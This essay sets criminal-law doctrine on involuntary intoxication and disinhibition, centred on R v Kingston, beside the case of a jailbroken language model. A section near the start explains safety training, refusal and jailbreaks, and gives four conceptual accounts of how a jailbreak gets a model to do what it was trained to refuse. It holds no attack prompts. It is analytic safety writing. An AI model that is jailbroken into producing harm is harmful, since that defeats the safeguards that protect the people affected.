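# Involuntary intoxication, disinhibition and jailbroken AI: what the Kingston case can and cannot show

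## Intent, excuse and restraint: the ideas the comparison needs

Suppose someone secretly disables the restraints that keep an agent from doing harm, and the agent then does harm on purpose. Is the agent at fault, and what does the harm show about the agent? Criminal courts face a version of this problem when a defendant claims that somebody spiked his drink. In *R v Kingston* (1994) the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that such a defendant is guilty if he still formed the intent that the offence requires. *Law Report* (Tan, 1994) summarised the ruling for newspaper readers that week.

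The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. A language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, normally declines to help with serious harm. People have found ways round this, known as jailbreaks, and a jailbroken model can look much like the man with the spiked drink. In both cases, an outsider interfered, a restraint stopped working, and the harmful conduct that followed looks deliberate.

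A person's fault for a harm doesn't always match what the harm shows about their character. A court may convict someone who acted far out of character, and it may be unable to fairly punish someone whose act did reveal a nasty streak. Criminal lawyers have worked far more on fault than on character, and have drawn some precise distinctions about it.

### The act and the state of mind

Most offences have two parts: a prohibited act (the *actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*). In Kingston, Lord Mustill described an offence as a prohibited act or omission together with whatever state of mind the statute or common-law rule requires (the passage is reproduced in the case digest *Involuntary Intoxication not a General Defence*). The act must be voluntary and may include a result. In homicide, for example, the prohibited act is a voluntary act that causes another person's death, as the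 philosopher Evan Tiffany explains in *Transferred Culpability and the Problem of Voluntary Intoxication* (2025). For the mental element, some offences require purpose or knowledge, while others require only recklessness (seeing a risk and taking it anyway) or negligence.

The two parts must also occur at the same time. A man has not committed murder if he plans on Monday to kill his neighbour, drops the idea, and then accidentally runs him over and kills him on Friday.

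If the mental element is missing, there is usually no crime, however bad the outcome. ICLR's *mens rea and actus reus*, a glossary entry from the body that publishes England's Law Reports, describes the case of a woman who won her appeal because she had not known how others were using her premises. The exceptions are strict liability offences, for which a prosecutor need not prove a state of mind.

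Intent is the form of mens rea that matters most for this comparison. To intend an act or a result, as the term is used here, is to have it as one's aim. The student guide *Mens rea* gives the example of a man who wants his wife dead, fetches a knife, sharpens it and stabs her. The guide also separates intent from motive and desire. Someone who kills a dying relative to end their pain may act out of kindness, but still intends to kill. Desire without intent is more common. A shopkeeper who would be delighted if his rival's premises burned down, but does nothing to cause a fire, has committed no offence.

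Intent can also exist with hardly any motive, as in the Court of Appeal case *R v Matteo Bottarelli* (2026). In June 2023 a hospital gardener knowingly took a very large quantity of heroin and crack cocaine, then attacked colleagues with a mattock and a scalpel. He had no history of violence at work and no known grudge. In a written statement before his trial, he accepted that he had meant to do one of them really serious harm but could not explain why. He denied any intent to kill. The trial judge therefore told the jury to decide, for each attack separately, whether he had aimed to kill, to injure seriously, or neither. They convicted him of two attempted murders, and his appeal depended on what the judge had told them about the drugs. Intent in this sense belongs to a particular act at a particular moment. It need not be a lasting feature of the person, so a finding of intent is, by itself,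 little evidence of what he is like on other days.

Intent does not settle moral blame either. Many people would put rather little blame on the mercy killer, who fully intended to kill, and a great deal on a reckless driver who only meant to get home early. Mustill claimed only that the mental element attracts disapproval in most cases.

### Denying the offence and pleading an excuse

A defendant can answer a charge by denying part of the offence or by offering an excuse. *Ignorance of Wrongdoing and Mens Rea* (2022), by the legal philosopher Douglas Husak, gives an example of a denial in which a man takes a coat, thinking it is his own. He needs no excuse, because theft requires a state of mind that he didn't have. By contrast, a man might take a coat he knows belongs to somebody else because a third person has threatened to shoot him if he refuses. He has done the act with the required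 state of mind, so he pleads duress. Duress is an excuse, which means it admits that the act was wrong but denies that he deserves blame for it.

He goes free whichever kind of answer he gives, but the difference may determine whether the state can put him on trial at all. Husak notes that moral philosophers tend to call the honest mistake an excuse too. To explain why criminal law does not, he draws on the philosopher Antony Duff, who argues that the community is entitled to call a person to account only once that person has committed an offence. Excuses are part of the account the person then gives. If taking the wrong coat were already an offence, the state could put every absent-minded guest on trial and leave them to explain themselves. Husak thinks Duff may be right about this, but he is not sure.

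The boundary between lacking mens rea and needing an excuse can produce odd results. Husak imagines two mentally ill men who each believe their dog is infallible. Darryl's dog tells him that his wife is a hostile Martian. If he kills her, he does not know that he is killing a human being, so he lacks the mens rea of murder. Kevin's dog tells him that God's plan requires his wife's death. If he kills her, he knows that she is human and means to kill her, so he has the mens rea and needs an excuse. Insanity would ordinarily be one, but a few American states, including Kansas, have abolished it as a separate defence, and Kevin would probably have no defence there.

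Husak finds this hard to defend, since both men's mistakes make them less blameworthy. He would widen mens rea so that people who do not realise they are doing wrong lack it. He concedes that this seems to contradict every penal code he knows of, although quite a few individual statutes make knowledge of the law an element of the offence. Even if he is right about where lawyers should draw the line, the two mistakes still differ, because Darryl is mistaken about what he is doing and Kevin about whether he ought to do it.

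David Brink, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, distinguishes two kinds of fault. *Narrow culpability* is the mental element that forms part of the wrong itself: purpose, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. *Broad culpability* is "the responsibility condition that makes wrongdoing blameworthy and without which wrongdoing ..." (quoted in Tiffany). A person may lack it because he acted under duress, or because he could not grasp or act on the reasons against what he did. In a talk (abstract in OxTalks, 2017), Brink connected narrow culpability with the quality of the agent's will, and broad culpability with fairness, since it is unfair to punish people for wrongs they were not responsible for.

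Part of the trouble is that lawyers have used "mens rea" in both a broad and a narrow sense. According to the encyclopedia entry *mens rea*, the term once commonly covered everything that makes an offender blameworthy, including the absence of excuses, and philosophers and psychologists often still use it that way. Modern lawyers usually mean only the mental element of the offence. So someone who protests that a drugged man cannot have had a guilty mind may well mean that he was not to blame, while the court is asking only whether the mental element was present.

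The distinction is most useful for *disinhibition*, a weakening of self-restraint in someone who still knows what he is doing and intends it. He is culpable in the narrow sense, so any argument in his favour has to concern broad culpability, and in particular his capacity to recognise the reasons against an act and hold back because of them. Philosophers call this capacity *reasons-responsiveness*.

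### Voluntary and involuntary intoxication

A woman who knowingly drinks four glasses of wine over dinner is voluntarily intoxicated. She remains so even if the wine is stronger than she thought, according to *Intoxication*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales. If she had asked for orange juice and a colleague had secretly added vodka, her intoxication would be involuntary.

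Neither state is a defence in itself. The first question is whether the drink or drug kept the person from forming the mens rea of the offence. Brooks, in *Involuntary Intoxication*, calls involuntary intoxication evidence for a defence, because it may help to show that the mental element was absent, and that absence leads to acquittal.

English judges have added a stricter rule for people who got themselves drunk. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Majewski* (1976), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who had assaulted a pub landlord after taking drink and drugs. It treated getting into that state as reckless enough to supply the fault for crimes of "basic intent", such as assault. *Making some Sense of Self-Induced Intoxication* (2009) explains that self-induced intoxication can support a plea that the defendant lacked mens rea only where the crime requires a "specific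 intent", as murder does.

The Majewski rule relies on the defendant's earlier choice to become intoxicated. Tiffany, writing about a similar doctrine in Canada, objects that this breaks the requirement that act and mental element coincide, and would prefer to make becoming dangerously intoxicated the offence, with any later assault as its consequence. The woman with the doctored orange juice made no such choice, so no earlier fault can stand in for a missing intent, and a court has to look at her state of mind when she acted. A language model does not choose to be jailbroken either, which is why people who draw the comparison use a spiked drink rather than voluntary drinking.

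### Refusal and how it fails

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write, the system picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats.

The parameters get their first useful values in *pretraining*. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of text from websites, books and computer code. A training program repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the piece of text that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that piece more probable. Developers filter the text to some extent, but it still contains chemistry lessons, fraudulent emails, letters of condolence and the speeches of fictional murderers, and a model that predicts well has to be able to continue all of them. At this stage the model has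 no settled habit of either helping people or declining their requests.

Further training turns the model into the assistant that the public uses. Developers train it on sample conversations in which an assistant answers well. They also have it produce its own answers, which people or other models score, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This training gives the model a *persona*, the character it presents in conversation, which by default is a helpful assistant. *Safety training* is the part of the process that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. If a request asks for help building a weapon, for example, a *refusal* (an answer that declines to help) scores well and an answer that complies scores badly. The model must still answer innocent questions about similar subjects, so the training also pushes it to distinguish these from harmful requests.

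Refusal of this kind is a learned tendency, stored in the same parameters as everything else the model can do. Companies often add filters around a model too, but those are separate programs. Safety training makes harmful answers less likely, generally without erasing what the model learned in pretraining. A person who shows restraint is usually holding back an impulse. Calling the model's learned tendency a restraint assumes that the model has such an impulse, which nothing in the training described so far implies.

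A *jailbreak* is an input, or a change to the model, that gets it to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. An input leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the same model may refuse the same request in its next conversation, while a change to the model can have a more lasting effect. The difference matters for the comparison with drugs because a drug acts on the brain without communicating anything to the person, whereas an input jailbreak is very often language, which the model processes as it does any other language. Such a jailbreak might work as a drug does, but it might also work like a lie or like a role given to an actor.

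### Four accounts of a jailbreak

There are at least four accounts of what a successful jailbreak does. More than one could be true, since different jailbreaks may work differently. Researchers can test some of them by looking at a model's internal representations, the patterns in its activity that track features of the input, such as whether a request is harmful.

A jailbreak may *remove a restraint*. The model would still register the request as harmful and be otherwise much the same, but it would no longer tend to refuse. This is the account that fits the spiked drink. If a model can have intent at all, its narrow culpability would survive the jailbreak, and any argument on its behalf would have to be about broad culpability.

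A jailbreak may instead *mislead the model about the facts*, so that it mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one. Like the man with the wrong coat, the model would then have no harmful intent to excuse, and the harm would mainly show how easily an outsider can deceive it.

On another account, a jailbreak *changes the model's character*. The model was pretrained on the words of a vast number of characters, and the jailbreak replaces the default assistant with one who does this sort of thing. The nearest human case would be a drug that gave someone desires he had never had. The harm would then be good evidence about the new persona but rather poor evidence about the default assistant, though it would show how easily that assistant can be displaced.

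Finally, a jailbreak may *expose an intent already there*, meaning that the model had a harmful aim before anyone interfered and safety training had only hidden it. This is the most alarming account and needs the most evidence, because pretraining would leave a model able to produce harmful text whether or not it had such an aim. It is easy to confuse this account with the removal of a restraint, since in both safety training was holding something back. But safety training might have held back only an ability, and ability doesn't imply intent, since many people are able to do terrible things they have never intended to do.

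## The Kingston case: a drugged intent is still an intent

In March 1992 Barry Kingston stood trial at Lewes Crown Court, alongside Kevin Penn, for indecently assaulting a 15-year-old boy. Penn had planned to blackmail Kingston by photographing and taping him in a compromising situation with the boy. According to Tan's newspaper report of the first appeal, Penn lured the boy to his flat, where the boy took a drink and some cannabis, fell asleep and later remembered nothing. Penn then invited Kingston to abuse him. Kingston did so, and Penn photographed and taped it.

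Penn admitted the assault but denied a further charge of giving the boy a stupefying drug. The jury convicted him of that as well.

Kingston admitted he had paedophile inclinations. According to the European Commission of Human Rights in *Kingston v. the United Kingdom* (1997), he claimed in his defence that Penn had secretly drugged him too, as part of the blackmail plan. He said he would not have acted as he did without the drug, and that he had no memory of what he had done.

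### The evidence of drugging

Some evidence supported this. Penn had sedatives in his flat. On the tape Kingston wondered aloud whether he was falling asleep, and asked, "Have you put something in my coffee?"

The evidence is suggestive, but it falls well short of what Kingston needed. Penn could have kept the sedatives for the boy. The remark about the coffee shows that Kingston felt drowsy and was suspicious, but a drug can make a man drowsy without much affecting what he decides to do next. Because of his memory loss, Kingston could not describe how the drug had affected his self-control, so others had to infer this from his ordinary behaviour and from what such drugs usually do.

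Kingston's barrister also wanted to question a prosecution witness, K.S., about a conversation some two years earlier, in which Penn had supposedly said that he put Valium in boys' drinks to make them compliant. The barrister argued that Penn therefore used drugs to obtain consent as well as to knock people out, which would help to show that he had manipulated Kingston in the same way. The judge refused to allow the questions because he thought the conversation showed at most that Penn was inclined to drug boys, and showed nothing about how he treated men who happened to be there.

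### The direction and the verdict

At the start of the trial, the defence asked the judge to rule on whether the jury could acquit Kingston if they found that he had intended the assault, but only because a drug given to him secretly had weakened his self-control. The judge ruled that the common law, the part of English law that judges have built up through their decisions, contained no such defence.

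He therefore gave the jurors a simpler question. If they thought that, because of drugs, Kingston did not intend, or might not have intended, to commit an indecent assault, they had to acquit. If they were sure that he did intend it, even if Penn had drugged him, the prosecution had proved that part of its case, "because a drugged intent is still an intent". The judge also warned them that forgetting an act afterwards is different from not intending it at the time.

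They convicted Kingston by ten votes to two, and the judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

The verdict did not settle whether Penn had drugged Kingston. The judge had left that question to the jurors, but they could convict without answering it. They could disagree about whether the coffee was drugged and still vote guilty, so long as they were sure about the intent. On appeal Lord Taylor, the Lord Chief Justice, took the verdict to mean that Kingston, drugged or not, had been able to form the necessary intent and had formed it. The appeal courts were deciding what would follow *if* the story of the drugging were true. Later accounts are often less careful. *The “Guilty Mind” In The Criminal Law*, by the criminal lawyer Sir John Smith (1997), presents the drugging as fact and dates the events to 1993, a year after the trial.

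### Lord Taylor's argument for acquittal

The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction on 6 May 1993. Lord Taylor accepted that Kingston had committed the prohibited act and had intended it. He thought that Kingston might still be entitled to an acquittal, and he argued for this from first principles. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. The criminal law forbids acts and not inclinations. It is no offence to have paedophile desires, but it is an offence to act on them.
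2. The law relies on people to hold such desires back. If the only reason why a person failed to do so is, or may be, that somebody else secretly drugged him, then that other person has removed the inhibition on which the law relies.
3. The operative fault is therefore not the defendant's.
4. An intent that he formed only because of somebody else's fault is not a *criminal* intent, so the mental element of the offence is missing.

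Taylor's argument depends heavily on the word "criminal". He described a drug that makes someone lose self-control and therefore form an intent he would not otherwise have formed. He never claimed that the drug had stopped Kingston from intending the assault. Since the drugged person does have an intent, "not a criminal intent" has to mean something like "an intent for which he is not to blame". In Brink's terms, Taylor inferred a lack of narrow culpability from a lack of broad culpability.

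Taylor noticed a resemblance to duress. He could have used it to argue that Kingston deserved an excuse, while conceding that the mental element was present. I suspect that would have been a better argument for most people who sympathize with Kingston, since they are troubled by the unfairness of blaming him.

The argument is also demanding, because the drug must be the *only* reason the defendant formed the intent. Penn had perhaps drugged Kingston, but he had also invited him to abuse a sleeping boy. To apply Taylor's test, a jury would have to ask whether a sober Kingston, in the same flat with the same opportunity, would have refused. Taylor held that once there was some evidence of involuntary intoxication, the Crown had to prove both that the defendant formed the intent and that it was criminal despite the drug.

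The trial judge never put that issue to the jurors, and the Court of Appeal could not be certain that they would have convicted if he had. The court also thought that he should have allowed the questions about Valium. It thought that the evidence made an acquittal by a properly directed jury more likely, but did not hold that disallowing the questions was enough to overturn the conviction.

### Lord Mustill on principle and precedent

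The prosecution appealed to the House of Lords, which had to decide whether a defendant who did the act with the necessary intent could still use involuntary intoxication as a defence and, if so, who had to prove what. On 21 July 1994 five Law Lords unanimously held that he could not, so the question of proof did not arise. Lord Mustill gave the reasons.

According to Tan's report of his speech, Mustill saw an "instinctive attraction" in the idea that a system of justice based on retribution should not punish someone for the results of an event outside his control. In the most favourable version of Kingston's case, as Mustill stated it, Kingston would ordinarily have kept his desires in check, even with a sleeping or unconscious boy in front of him. The drug temporarily changed his mentality or personality, and weakened his resistance so much that his desires overcame it. Mustill called this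 "a case of disinhibition". The drug, as Tan renders his words, was "not alleged to have created the desire but enabled it to be released".

By "not alleged", Mustill meant only that the defence had not put its case that way. He was not making a finding about how sedatives work, and the jury had not even decided that Kingston had taken one. This matters because people who compare Kingston with an AI system tend to rely on that sentence.

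Mustill saw three ways Kingston might escape liability. A defence might follow from general principles of criminal law, earlier cases might already have established one, or the House of Lords might create one.

On general principles, he rejected Taylor's inference that a blameless defendant lacks criminal intent. He explained that *rea* in *mens rea* refers to "the criminality of the act in which the mind is engaged", not to its moral character. Moral judgments may properly affect the punishment, but they do not decide whether someone has committed the offence.

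Mustill could accept Taylor's starting point, that the law forbids acts and not inclinations, because Kingston had done the forbidden act. He could even accept that Kingston was not at fault for being drugged. He objected that neither point removes the intent the jury had found.

As a reply to what Taylor actually argued, this seems to me decisive.

However, it does not show that Kingston had no excuse, since a person who acts under duress also has the required state of mind and is still acquitted. Mustill therefore had to consider the other two possibilities.

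The search for precedent began with *Pearson's Case* (1835), from which Taylor had taken the idea that people are not responsible for a state that somebody else tricked them into. Pearson had beaten his wife to death with a rake handle while drunk. Mr Justice Park's remark about people tricked into drunkenness was *obiter*, meaning that he did not need it to decide the case, so it did not bind later courts. Mustill, whom Brooks quotes, could not rely on it "as a foundation for a modern law of involuntary intoxication".

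The other old source was Sir Matthew Hale's *History of the Pleas of the Crown*, published in 1736. Hale denied drunkards any privilege for madness they had brought on themselves, but made an exception for people intoxicated through no fault of their own. *The People v Rogers*, a New York judgment of 1858, gives Hale's example of a patient whose unskilful physician administers the drugs. Mustill accepted that Hale and Park could both be read as consistent with Kingston's defence, but did not think either established it. Hale's passage also fits the case poorly because it concerns drink that deprives people of their reason, whereas Kingston's defence assumed that he knew what he was doing and lacked the self-control to stop.

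Mustill also reviewed more recent cases, several from abroad. The list in *Involuntary Intoxication not a General Defence* includes two Scottish cases in which somebody had spiked a man's lager. Mustill found nothing in any of this material that established the defence.

### Whether to create a new defence

Mustill was willing to consider creating a defence. No court had recognised a new general defence in modern times, but he thought that "the criminal law must not stand still", and that novelty alone should not deter judges if the step was practical, just and suitable for a court to take. He concluded, however, that the proposed defence faced difficulties at every point.

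One difficulty of principle bears on Taylor's claim about the lost inhibition. English law does not excuse a person merely because he acted on an irresistible impulse that came from within. It would convict a man with Kingston's desires whose self-control failed because of his temperament, not a drug, even though he may be no more to blame for his temperament than Kingston was for the drugged coffee. Mustill thought a court would have to reconcile that rule with a defence for someone whose impulse came partly from his own drives and partly from a drug.

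Taylor might have answered that somebody else was to blame in Kingston's case, but Penn's guilt does not establish Kingston's innocence, because two people can both be at fault for the same harm. It also seems odd to make the excuse depend on a villain, since a hospital that accidentally gave a patient the wrong tablets could weaken his self-control just as much. The objection shows only that the law should have a reason for treating the two men differently, and excusing both would also remove the inconsistency.

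Mustill's next objection concerned proof. Witnesses would have to describe the defendant's personality and susceptibilities, and pharmacists would have to explain the disinhibiting effects of a range of drugs. This burden is real but perhaps not overwhelming. Courts already hear medical experts when a defendant pleads insanity, and even under the trial judge's direction the jury had to consider how drugs might have affected Kingston's intent. It would be harder to decide how a particular man would have behaved sober on an occasion when he may have been drugged.

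He gave more weight to the danger of false claims. A defendant can already lie about a spiked drink to suggest that he had no intent, but he then has to persuade the jury that he may not have meant to do something he appeared to do deliberately. Under Taylor's rule he could admit the intent and claim only that he would have resisted without the drug. That is much easier to say, and the prosecution would have to disprove it.

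Mustill's last objection was that justice did not require a new defence, because a judge could take account of reduced blame when sentencing. He thought the judge, who can choose from a range of sentences, was better placed than a jury, which can only convict or acquit, to weigh the wrong done to the victim, the defendant's frailties and the effects of the drug.

Sentencing is a less complete answer than this suggests. The judge must still decide whether the drugging happened, so some of the problems of proof move to a later stage. A judge also cannot give a lighter sentence where the law fixes the penalty, as it does for murder. The Irish Law Reform Commission's *Report on Intoxication* (1995) assumed that the mandatory life sentence for murder would be abolished, so that judges could take intoxication into account there too. And a shorter sentence is unlikely to satisfy a person who thinks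 that Kingston deserved no blame, because he would still be found guilty.

Only some of these objections depend on the difficulty of proof. If scientists developed a reliable test for whether a drug had destroyed someone's self-control, the worries about expert evidence and false claims would shrink, but the point about the meaning of *mens rea* and the comparison with internal impulses would be unaffected. Mustill's preference for leaving the matter to sentencing is a policy judgment, and other legal systems have judged differently. The House itself indicated that any such defence would need a legislative framework.

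### What the ruling covers

The House approved the trial judge's direction, including the part that favoured Kingston, which was that a drugged defendant must still be acquitted if he did not form the intent or may not have formed it. The Irish Law Reform Commission recommended a defence along the lines of Kingston, which it took to apply when intoxication made someone *incapable* of forming an intent. The judge's direction was a little more favourable to defendants, because the jury had to decide whether Kingston had in fact formed the intent, and a person may fail to form an intent that he was capable of forming.

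The stricter Majewski rule for people who chose to get drunk does not apply to a defendant who was drugged without knowing it. According to the Irish commissioners, Mustill gave a further reason for that rule, besides the defendant's earlier recklessness: the law may bar a defendant from relying on the lack of a mental element when he caused that lack himself. A defendant who did not know he was taking anything did not cause it.

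Under the Kingston ruling, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors, there is no defence where the defendant formed the required mental element "despite or because of the intoxication". Kingston's lawyers claimed that the drug had released an existing desire, but the rule as prosecutors apply it does not depend on that. Because it includes intent formed "because of" intoxication, it would seem to cover a drug that gave a person an entirely new desire, provided he then acted on it intentionally. A conviction under this rule is therefore no evidence that the defendant had the desire all along.

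Some later writing obscures the rule. In his procedure for deciding such cases, Brooks asks whether the defendant had the mental element before he took the drug, and treats an intent formed afterwards as not the defendant's "operative fault" (Taylor's phrase). This approach is hard to reconcile with the direction that the House approved, which concerned only Kingston's intention at the time of the act.

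### The remitted appeal and the complaint to Strasbourg

The House sent the case back to the Court of Appeal, which had not yet dealt with some of Kingston's other grounds. On 21 March 1995 Lord Taylor, sitting with two different colleagues, upheld the conviction. The court held that the trial judge had not been wrong to exclude the conversation about Valium. It had previously thought the evidence relevant, but it had also thought then that Kingston had a defence of involuntary intoxication. Without that defence, evidence that Penn used drugs to make people compliant was much less relevant. The court also found nothing wrong with the direction on intent.

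Kingston then complained to the European Commission of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which at the time screened complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights. The first of his two complaints was that his second appeal had been unfair, because the judges had not warned his barrister that they might change their minds about the Valium evidence. The Commission disagreed because the parties had argued the point fully at the first appeal, Lord Taylor had given both judgments, and the court's earlier view had rested on a defence that no longer existed.

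His other, more interesting complaint relied on Article 7 of the Convention, which forbids a state to convict someone of an act that was not a crime when he did it. Kingston argued that English law had recognised a defence of involuntary intoxication at the time of the assault, and that the House of Lords had made him a criminal after the event by removing it.

The Commission distinguished changing the law from clarifying it. Judges may clarify the rules of criminal liability as cases arise, provided the result is consistent with the essence of the offence and people could reasonably have foreseen it. The Commission accepted the House's finding that no settled line of authority had established the defence. Even the Court of Appeal, in ruling for Kingston, had reasoned from first principles and had not claimed to follow an existing rule. That ruling came in 1993, more than a year after his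 trial, so he could not have relied on it when he acted. On 9 April 1997 the Commission unanimously declared his application inadmissible.

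## Which drugged defendants the law excuses

Kingston lost because the jury was sure that he had intended the assault. Some other defendants whose drinks were spiked go free, in England and elsewhere, depending largely on what the drug did to them. The law may excuse a defendant if the drug stopped him from forming an intent, took away conscious control of his body, left him unable to tell right from wrong, or left him unable to hold back. Kingston claimed disinhibition, which is none of these, though it is close to the last.

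### Four other effects of a drug

Brooks quotes an example from *Intoxication and Criminal Liability* (2009), a report by the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales. An involuntarily intoxicated man throws a brick at somebody without realising that it might hit them or make them fear being hit. He has committed no offence that requires intention or recklessness, because he neither intended the harm nor saw the risk of it. If he had chosen to get drunk, the Majewski rule could have made him guilty of assault.

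Unlike the brick-thrower, a person in a state of *automatism* moves without conscious control, and the law does not count the movement as a voluntary act. English judges require a total loss of control, so a driver in a trance who can still steer does not qualify. Tiffany discusses the Canadian case of Cindy Talock, who drank three cups of vodka punch over four hours at a party. Somebody had added a date-rape drug, which put her into what he calls a state akin to automatism. She tried to drive home, and police stopped her and charged her with driving under the influence. Tiffany thinks that by then she had no more control over whether she tried to drive or passed out at the party than over whether she would crash. Driving off can look purposeful even when the driver lacks that control, so an onlooker can't safely infer intent from how the conduct looks.

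A person may also act deliberately but be unable to tell that the act is wrong. The Australian Attorney-General's Department describes the Queensland case of Peter Walsh (1984) in *Commonwealth Criminal Code: Guide for practitioners*. Walsh was celebrating a football win when he drank from a glass that may have contained a hallucinogen. He went home in the early hours, took a knife from the kitchen and called on a neighbour who had known him since he was a child. He told her that he had locked himself out and did not want to wake his parents. While she was getting linen to make him a bed, he stabbed her repeatedly.

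Walsh was acquitted of attempted murder and lesser offences because the drug had left him unable "either to control his conduct or appreciate that he was doing wrong". That wording covers two incapacities, so the case is not a pure example of either. The knife and the plausible story show that he could still plan. But a person can be capable of planning and still be badly deluded about whether he ought to act, so the cover story does not prove that Walsh knew he was doing wrong. According to the guide, amendments to the Queensland code would probably deny the same defence to a later defendant in his position.

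In the Scottish case *Cardle v Mulrainey* (1992), somebody had put amphetamine in Mulrainey's lager. He then tried to start other people's vehicles, meaning to take them away, and stole property from one. The sheriff, who was the trial judge, found that Mulrainey knew what he was doing and knew it was wrong, but that the drug had made him *unable to refrain* from it. The sheriff acquitted him on this finding of complete inability, though it is doubtful whether amphetamine can really do that to a person.

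A disinhibited person differs from all of these people. He controls his movements, forms the intent, knows that the act is wrong and keeps some power to stop, although the drug makes stopping harder.

The boundary with Mulrainey's condition is the hardest to find in practice, because a man who could not have stopped may behave exactly like one who could have. Kingston's own case is unclear on this point. In the version Lord Mustill considered, the drug weakened his resistance until his desires overcame it, which could mean that he had some resistance left or none. The jury never had to decide which, because he would have been guilty under English law either way.

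### Why disinhibition is not automatism

A defendant in Kingston's position might argue that without his normal restraints he was not really in control, and so was not acting voluntarily. The English Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Coley* (2013), which covered three appeals, rules out that argument. Glancy, Patel and colleagues describe the facts in *An International Comparison and Review of Self-Induced Intoxication Causing Automatism* (2023).

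Coley had smoked cannabis all day. That night he put on a balaclava, went to his neighbour's house and stabbed her repeatedly. He said he had blacked out, and three psychiatrists thought the cannabis might have caused a brief psychotic episode. His plea of automatism failed both because he had taken the drug voluntarily and because he had not completely lost control.

Another defendant, McGhee, attacked several people in a shop with a knife after mixing alcohol with prescription tranquillisers. On appeal, the court held that the mixture had disinhibited him, but that this did not amount to automatism. Even if it had, he could not have relied on automatism as a defence, because he knew the dangers of the combination.

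McGhee and Coley had both chosen to take drink or drugs, unlike a man whose drink was spiked. But their choice mattered only to the second of the court's two points, which the Crown Prosecution Service lists separately. The first is that disinhibition from drink or drugs is not automatism. The second is that a person cannot plead automatism that he brought on by his own drinking or drug-taking. The first point applies to Kingston as much as to McGhee, since a drug has the same effect on a man's control over his body whether or not he chose to take it.

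### The Scottish test

Scottish judges reached a similar result by focusing more on the defendant's capacity to reason than on intent. The leading case is *Ross v HM Advocate* (1991), summarised automatically in Casemine's *Ross v. HM Advocate*. Somebody had secretly put five or six tablets of temazepam, a sedative, and some LSD into Ross's can of lager. About half an hour later he began screaming and attacking strangers with a knife, severely injuring several. The police arrested him only after a long struggle, and he calmed down in hospital after further medication.

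The trial judge told the jury that the drugs were not a ground for acquitting Ross. Under an older decision, mental incapacity could lead to acquittal only if it amounted to insanity, and Ross had not pleaded insanity. The appeal court overruled the older decision on this point and quashed his convictions. It held that a defendant lacks mens rea if he suffered a *total alienation of reason* caused by something external that he did not bring on himself and could not have foreseen.

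The summary also reports that the prosecution must still prove the mental element beyond reasonable doubt. Glancy and colleagues write instead that the accused must prove automatism on the balance of probabilities. Casemine's version fits better with the authorities the court cited, which put the burden on the accused only for insanity.

*Cardle v Mulrainey* followed a year later and showed how strictly the courts would read the word "total". The prosecutor appealed against Mulrainey's acquittal and won. Lord Hope held that a man who knew what he was doing, and knew that it was wrong, had not suffered a total alienation of reason. He treated the inability to exert self-control as similar to provocation, which may lighten a sentence but does not show an absence of mens rea. He also relied on the sheriff's findings that Mulrainey had intended to start the vehicles, steal them and drive them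 away.

Lord Hope accepted, at least for argument's sake, that the drug had left Mulrainey unable to refrain, and still held that he should have been convicted. If a complete inability to refrain does not lead to acquittal in Scotland, weakened self-restraint certainly does not. Some of the language in Ross could have supported acquitting him, since that court had also spoken of a total loss of control of the accused's actions in regard to the crime. Lord Hope quoted the phrase but evidently did not think it covered a man who was acting on his intentions.

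### American law and prescribed medicines

American law gives more weight to self-control, at least on paper. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, contains a defence of involuntary intoxication in section 2.08(4). It applies if the intoxication left the defendant without *substantial capacity* either to appreciate that his conduct was criminal or wrongful, or to conform his conduct to the law. The second test would give Mulrainey a strong defence, and the word "substantial" means that he need not have lost all control.

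The Model Penal Code has legal force only in states that adopt it. *The Defense of Involuntary Intoxication by Prescribed Medications* (2015), a review of American appeals, reports that some states have put the defence into their criminal codes, some rely on judges' decisions, and a few have not yet explicitly recognised it.

American judges traditionally recognised four kinds of involuntary intoxication. A person might be forced to take the substance, have a *pathological* reaction to it because of an abnormal condition of his own, take medicine on a doctor's advice, or make an innocent mistake about a substance's intoxicating effects. A spiked drink would most naturally fit the last kind. A defendant whose intoxication was involuntary still has to show that it affected his mind severely enough to excuse him.

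The review names *City of Minneapolis v Altimus* (1976) as the start of the modern defence. Altimus had driven after taking diazepam (Valium) and argued that he had not known about its intoxicating effects. The Minnesota Supreme Court set three requirements for defendants who blame a prescribed medicine:

1. The defendant did not know, and had no reason to know, that the medicine could intoxicate him.
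2. The medicine, and not some other substance, caused the criminal conduct.
3. The medicine made him legally insane at the time.

Most other American courts also apply their ordinary insanity test at the last stage, with a drug as the cause instead of a mental illness. A disinhibited defendant's chances therefore depend on where he is tried. He has an argument if the local test excuses people who could not control their conduct, but almost none if it excuses only those who could not understand the act or know that it was wrong.

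A Florida case, *Brancaccio v. State*, illustrates the second possibility. The defendant produced evidence that the antidepressant sertraline was affecting him badly when he committed a murder. The court found that he was not insane, because he knew the killing was wrong and took steps to avoid detection. In *Perkins v. United States* (1915), by contrast, a federal appeal court overturned a manslaughter conviction where there was evidence that chloral hydrate, prescribed for nervousness, had made the defendant delirious.

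The review drew on a legal database search that found 219 appeals decided up to the end of 2012. It excluded unpublished opinions, cases that were only about illegal drugs, and cases where the defendant cited medication for some purpose other than the plea, such as a lighter sentence. That left 98 appeals, 50 of them about violent crimes.

The review breaks down outcomes only for the 18 defendants who blamed an antidepressant. The defence failed at trial for all 18, either because they had too little evidence to put it to the jury or because the court or jury rejected it. The appeal courts sent two of the cases back because they found enough evidence for a jury to consider, but they did not acquit the defendants. In 12 others, they upheld the result because the defendant's proof was too weak or the evidence contradicted him.

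Two in eighteen is not a reliable success rate, because the sample consists mostly of people who had already lost at trial. Defendants who win have no reason to appeal, and prosecutors seldom appeal against an acquittal. The review is more useful on why defendants lost. Some could not show that they had taken the medicine. Of the 45 who blamed sedatives or narcotic painkillers, 20 had also taken alcohol or illegal drugs, which often led the court to treat the intoxication as voluntary.

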